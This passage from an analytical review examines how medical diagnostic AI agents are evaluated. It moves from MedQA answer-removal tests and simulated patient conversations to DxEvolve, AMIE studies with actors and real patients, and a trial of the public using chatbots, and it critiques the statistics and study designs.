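| Conversation with a simulated patient | Whether the agent asks for what it needs | Computing time and some human checking | Exam cases, and the models that play and mark them |
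| Real patient records | Whether the agent's diagnosis matches the hospital's | Access to data and ethical approval | Medical text that the base model has read |
| Trained actors | Whether the agent can take a history from a person | Actors, comparison doctors and specialist raters | Scripted, often typical cases |
| Members of the public with a script | Whether people can use the agent's advice | Hundreds of participants | Scripted cases |
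| Real patients | Whether the agent helps with actual illness | Months of work and close medical supervision | Little, unless the agent influences the final diagnosis |

Most studies at these levels measured how well a system performed without comparing it with an unpractised version, so they don't show how much practice improved it.

### Taking away the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 of 100 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. In their printed example, the original answer was reassurance. If a model reasons that the patient only needs reassurance, it should reject the remaining options and choose the new one, but if it relies on familiarity, it will probably pick an unnecessary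 test or treatment.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 18 and 25 answers each, but the article's text and table don't match on which model lost how many.

The published 95% intervals don't fit 68 questions either. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, so the team may have calculated them on an earlier set of 74. This hardly matters for the larger losses, which chance can't plausibly explain, but DeepSeek-R1's loss of six questions is borderline. Under the exact McNemar test, it is significant only if the model got no question right in the altered form that it had missed in the original.

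Bedi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that the models rely on patterns more than reasoning. That may be partly right, but the altered questions are also harder in another way. A model can answer an ordinary question by choosing the best of four options, even if it can't rule out the others. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to rule out every other option. No doctors took the altered questions, so it is unclear how much a competent person's score would drop.

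The new option was also correct every time. A model that habitually chose it would do well without any reasoning, so a better test would include the option in some questions where it is wrong.

An auditor can use this method by giving an agent the original and altered questions before and after practice. If the agent then answers 50 more of the originals correctly but almost no more of the altered versions, practice mainly helped it recognise familiar answers. A gain on both would be more encouraging, but the agent would still be answering MedQA questions that supply all the findings.

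### Turning exam cases into conversations

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) removed that help in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*. Their method, CRAFT-MD, starts with 2,000 written cases, most of them from MedQA. One language model plays the patient, the model under test asks questions and gives a diagnosis, and another model grades the diagnosis. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* lists CRAFT-MD among the newer methods that better reflect real clinical settings.

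GPT-4 diagnosed 82% of the cases correctly when it saw the full description and four options. Without the options, its accuracy fell to 49%. When it also had to get the information by questioning the patient, its accuracy nearly halved, to 26%.

*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board exam questions, and diagnostic accuracy was again lower in conversation than on the written case. AgentClinic also reported lower accuracy in conversation, with patients made from MedQA questions.

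A low score in such a test is more informative than a high one. If an agent can't get the necessary facts from a patient who answers every question clearly, it will probably struggle with real people. But an agent that has practised on thousands of simulated patients may do well because it has learned how language models play patients. The cases also come largely from the exam, and in CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 both played the patient and marked the answers. Zhang's held-out patients belong at this level too, because they started as exam questions.

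### DxEvolve: learning from real patients' records

Real records contain diagnoses that a hospital reached without a language model. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) built DxEvolve, a doctor agent that learns from such records much as Agent Hospital's agents learn from simulated patients (*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*). After each case, DxEvolve writes a lesson on the pattern of illness, which tests to order and how to interpret them.

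The records cover 2,400 people who came to a Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel). The agent starts with the patient's complaint and history, and must request examinations, blood tests and scans before it gives a diagnosis. Ren and colleagues let it learn from 2,000 patients and tested it on the other 400.

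They also tested the agent without its stored lessons, making this one of the few studies to isolate the effect of experience. The lessons improved accuracy by an average of 9.1% across several base models. Nearly all the improvement came from the first 1,000 patients, and the next 1,000 added only 0.9%. Without access to medical guidelines and research abstracts, the agent's accuracy fell by 0.9%, so looking up reference text explains little of its performance.

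The team then tried the lessons from Boston on 293 patients at the Chinese PLA General Hospital, using translated records. For the three conditions found in both hospitals' records, the lessons improved accuracy by about 5%, a little over half the benefit in Boston. Some of what the agent learned was probably specific to how doctors in Boston order tests and describe results.

Two other conditions at the Chinese hospital, liver abscess and urinary tract infection, did not appear in the practice cases, but the lessons still improved accuracy on them by 4.5%. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the lessons contain general diagnostic skills, but only 11 of the patients had a urinary tract infection. If the average gives the two conditions equal weight, as it appears to, one more correct diagnosis among those 11 patients for each base model would raise it by 4.5 percentage points, enough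 to produce the whole gain.

In a separate test on 80 of the Boston patients, DxEvolve scored 90.4% with the strongest base models, while doctors in an earlier study had scored 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. The doctors had the complete record, whereas the agent had to request each piece of information, and Ren and colleagues sensibly treat the doctors' score as a reference point.

Records also have limits. They contain only the tests the original doctors ordered, so the agent benefits from those doctors' judgement about whom to scan. No patient has to describe symptoms to the agent, and its base models were trained on much of the same medical literature as other models.

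DxEvolve makes it plausible that written lessons from real patients can improve diagnosis in an outside hospital. Lessons from simulated patients might not carry over as well. A fairly cheap experiment would settle much of this question by giving the same agent lessons from 2,000 simulated patients with the same four conditions, then testing it on the same records from Boston and China.

### AMIE with trained actors

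The strongest published case in favour of simulated practice is AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained it partly on consultations that it held with itself. The procedure worked as follows:

1. For each disease, a program retrieved 60 passages from the web about symptoms, treatment and the people who typically get it. AMIE used them to write patients.
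2. AMIE played the patient, the doctor and a moderator in a conversation.
3. AMIE then acted as a critic of the doctor, and the doctor used the criticism to improve the consultation.
4. A program discarded conversations in which the doctor missed the assigned diagnosis, and the team trained AMIE's parameters on the rest.
5. The new version of AMIE started again from the beginning.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 diseases. The process is at least as circular as Agent Hospital, because one model wrote the patients, played them, treated them and criticised the treatment.

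The test, however, took place outside that loop. Clinicians in Canada, the United Kingdom and India supplied 159 scenarios. Trained actors played each patient twice in a text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the correct one significantly more often than the doctors' lists did, whether specialists counted only the top diagnosis or up to ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

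Tu and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because doctors rarely diagnose by text chat, and AMIE's longer messages may have seemed more caring. Only ten scenarios mainly described patients without a new disease of concern, while much of primary care consists of ruling such diseases out. Still, the result counts against dismissing simulated practice entirely, because a system trained partly on patients it had invented performed very well with people, on cases it had not written.

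But the study doesn't isolate what the simulation contributed. AMIE's training also included 11,450 MedQA questions, 89,027 transcripts of real consultations, and smaller sets of answers and summaries written by clinicians. The main results compare AMIE with doctors, not with a version of AMIE trained on the same data without the simulated consultations. The team found that criticism improved the simulated conversations, but a language model judged that improvement within the simulation.

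When the team had AMIE diagnose the patients from the doctors' conversations, it did about as well as it had from its own, which suggests that it was roughly as good as the doctors at gathering information and better at interpreting it. Simulated consultations should be especially useful for learning to ask questions, but exam questions and the base model's earlier training could also have taught AMIE to interpret the answers. This weakens the case that simulation produced AMIE's advantage, though AMIE may have needed the simulated practice just to question patients as well as the doctors did.

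*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* later extended the test to three visits per patient, usually about two days apart, and again compared AMIE with primary care doctors in random order. The extra visits make the test more demanding, but measuring what simulated practice added would require a comparison with a version of AMIE that did not have it.

### Ordinary people using a language model

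A trained actor knows the case and answers clearly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people without that training. Their randomised study had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom and first appeared as a preprint in 2025.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who becomes ill at home. Each participant imagined being the patient in one scenario and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

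The models also worked through the scenarios without a human user. In another comparison, a language model took the participant's place, with instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and not draw on medical knowledge.

| Who worked through the scenario | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The language model alone | 94.9% on average |
| A simulated user with a language model | 60.7% on average |
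| A person with a language model | At most 34.5%, depending on the model |
| A person in the control group | 47.0% |

People with a language model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at choosing the right level of care. They chose the right level at most 44.2% of the time, although the models alone averaged 56.3%.

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, compared with about 95% when it read the scenario itself. This gap of roughly 30 percentage points often arose because people left out important details. The rate fell by at least another 30 points in participants' final answers, because people did not pick out or accept the relevant suggestion.

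One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that seemed to follow a takeaway meal, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted this. In another case, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

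A doctor might have asked the person with stomach pain where it hurt. Such questions are less necessary with a simulated patient, because a language model with the whole case in its prompt tends to mention what matters. An agent can treat 10,000 such patients without learning to draw out a detail that the patient considers unimportant. In Bean and colleagues' study, replacing people with simulated users raised the success rate by at least 26 percentage points, and the simulated results poorly predicted how people would do.

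Bean and colleagues picked out MedQA questions related to their scenarios. The models did well on them, but these scores did not predict how well people would do with the models' help either. If a doctor agent's MedQA score rises from 88% to 92%, that alone is little reason to expect its users to make better decisions.

The study has important limits. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well. The models were general chatbots that are now well out of date, and they were not set up to take a history as AMIE does. Newer models may ask better questions.

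Bean and colleagues also did not test an agent that had practised on simulated patients, which could help if it teaches the agent to ask about missing details. Their design would suit such a test well. Participants would be randomly assigned to use either the practised agent or the same base model without practice. An improvement in the participants' own decisions would be much better evidence that practice helps than a higher exam score.

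### AMIE with patients who were actually ill

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE in a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but not emergency problems chatted with it up to five days before their appointment. A doctor watched every chat by video link and could stop it. Research staff sent the chat, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses to the doctor or nurse practitioner due to see the patient, who was not always the patient's regular clinician.

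Eight weeks after the appointment, three specialists in internal medicine read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first for 55 (56%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. It had ranked it in the top three for 73 patients and included it somewhere in a list of up to seven for 88 (90%).

Blinded reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patients and reading their medical records as well as AMIE's chat.

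That arrangement was good for the patients, but it introduces a little circularity. The final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test, and the clinicians may have seen AMIE's suggestions before making it. In 57% of the 44 survey responses from clinicians who had looked at the chat or summary, the clinician reported that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses the researchers graded it against. It was somewhat more accurate for the 52 patients without a confirming test than for the other 46, but the difference wasn't significant, and minor illnesses that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

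The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat. That is reassuring, but zero stops in 100 patients is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, so it doesn't show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needed an ambulance.

Real patients behaved differently from scripted ones. Two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their file, and the researchers had to exclude them because one problem involved pregnancy and the other mental health. Patients also tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, particularly on trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may reflect a basic limit of tests with actors.

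The clinic's version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 with no special medical training. The team used simulated patients and clinicians' feedback only to refine the model's instructions. Halfway through the study, they switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Flash model because of delays.

The thousands of simulated consultations that Tu and colleagues used in training therefore can't explain the good results in the clinic. The results suggest that a strong general model may do well without such training, though only a direct comparison on similar patients could show whether the training would still help. The study also had no group of patients who went to their appointments without AMIE, so it can't show whether the chats improved care.

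### From an exam gain to a clinical gain

A developer who claims that an exam gain is also a clinical gain has to show that the agent's practice improves patient outcomes. As with the exam, the developer should compare the practised agent with an otherwise identical agent that has not practised and with one that has only read the reference text.

Real records are the sensible place to start, because all the agents can diagnose the same patients. Suppose the developer wants to detect an improvement of 5 percentage points from practice, and that for 15% of patients one of the practised and unpractised agents is right and the other is wrong. By the paired-comparison formula used for exam questions, about 470 records would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The records should come from a hospital that had no part in the agent's development, and they should include people with nothing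 seriously wrong.

The developer should then test the agents with people. Actors can repeat the same case with each agent, which keeps the number of participants manageable. Members of the public can't do this fairly because they would remember the first conversation, so a study like Bean and colleagues' has to assign each person to one agent. The study should score the person's final decision, since correct advice doesn't help if the person doesn't follow it.

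A trial with real patients needs similar care. Either the people who decide the final diagnosis should not see the agent's suggestions, or the trial should rely on test results and later events. It should also count missed emergencies, unnecessary tests and harm from treatment. An agent could find a few more diagnoses by sending everyone for a scan, which would look like progress if the trial measured only a diagnostic score.

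If the unpractised agent has the right diagnosis among its top three for 75% of patients and practice raises this to 80%, such a trial would need about 1,090 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The clinic in Brodeur and colleagues' study took about seven months to complete 100 chats, and at that rate would need more than twelve years for the whole trial. Many clinics would therefore have to take part, and the trial would be hard to justify before the agent had shown a benefit on outside records and with ordinary people.
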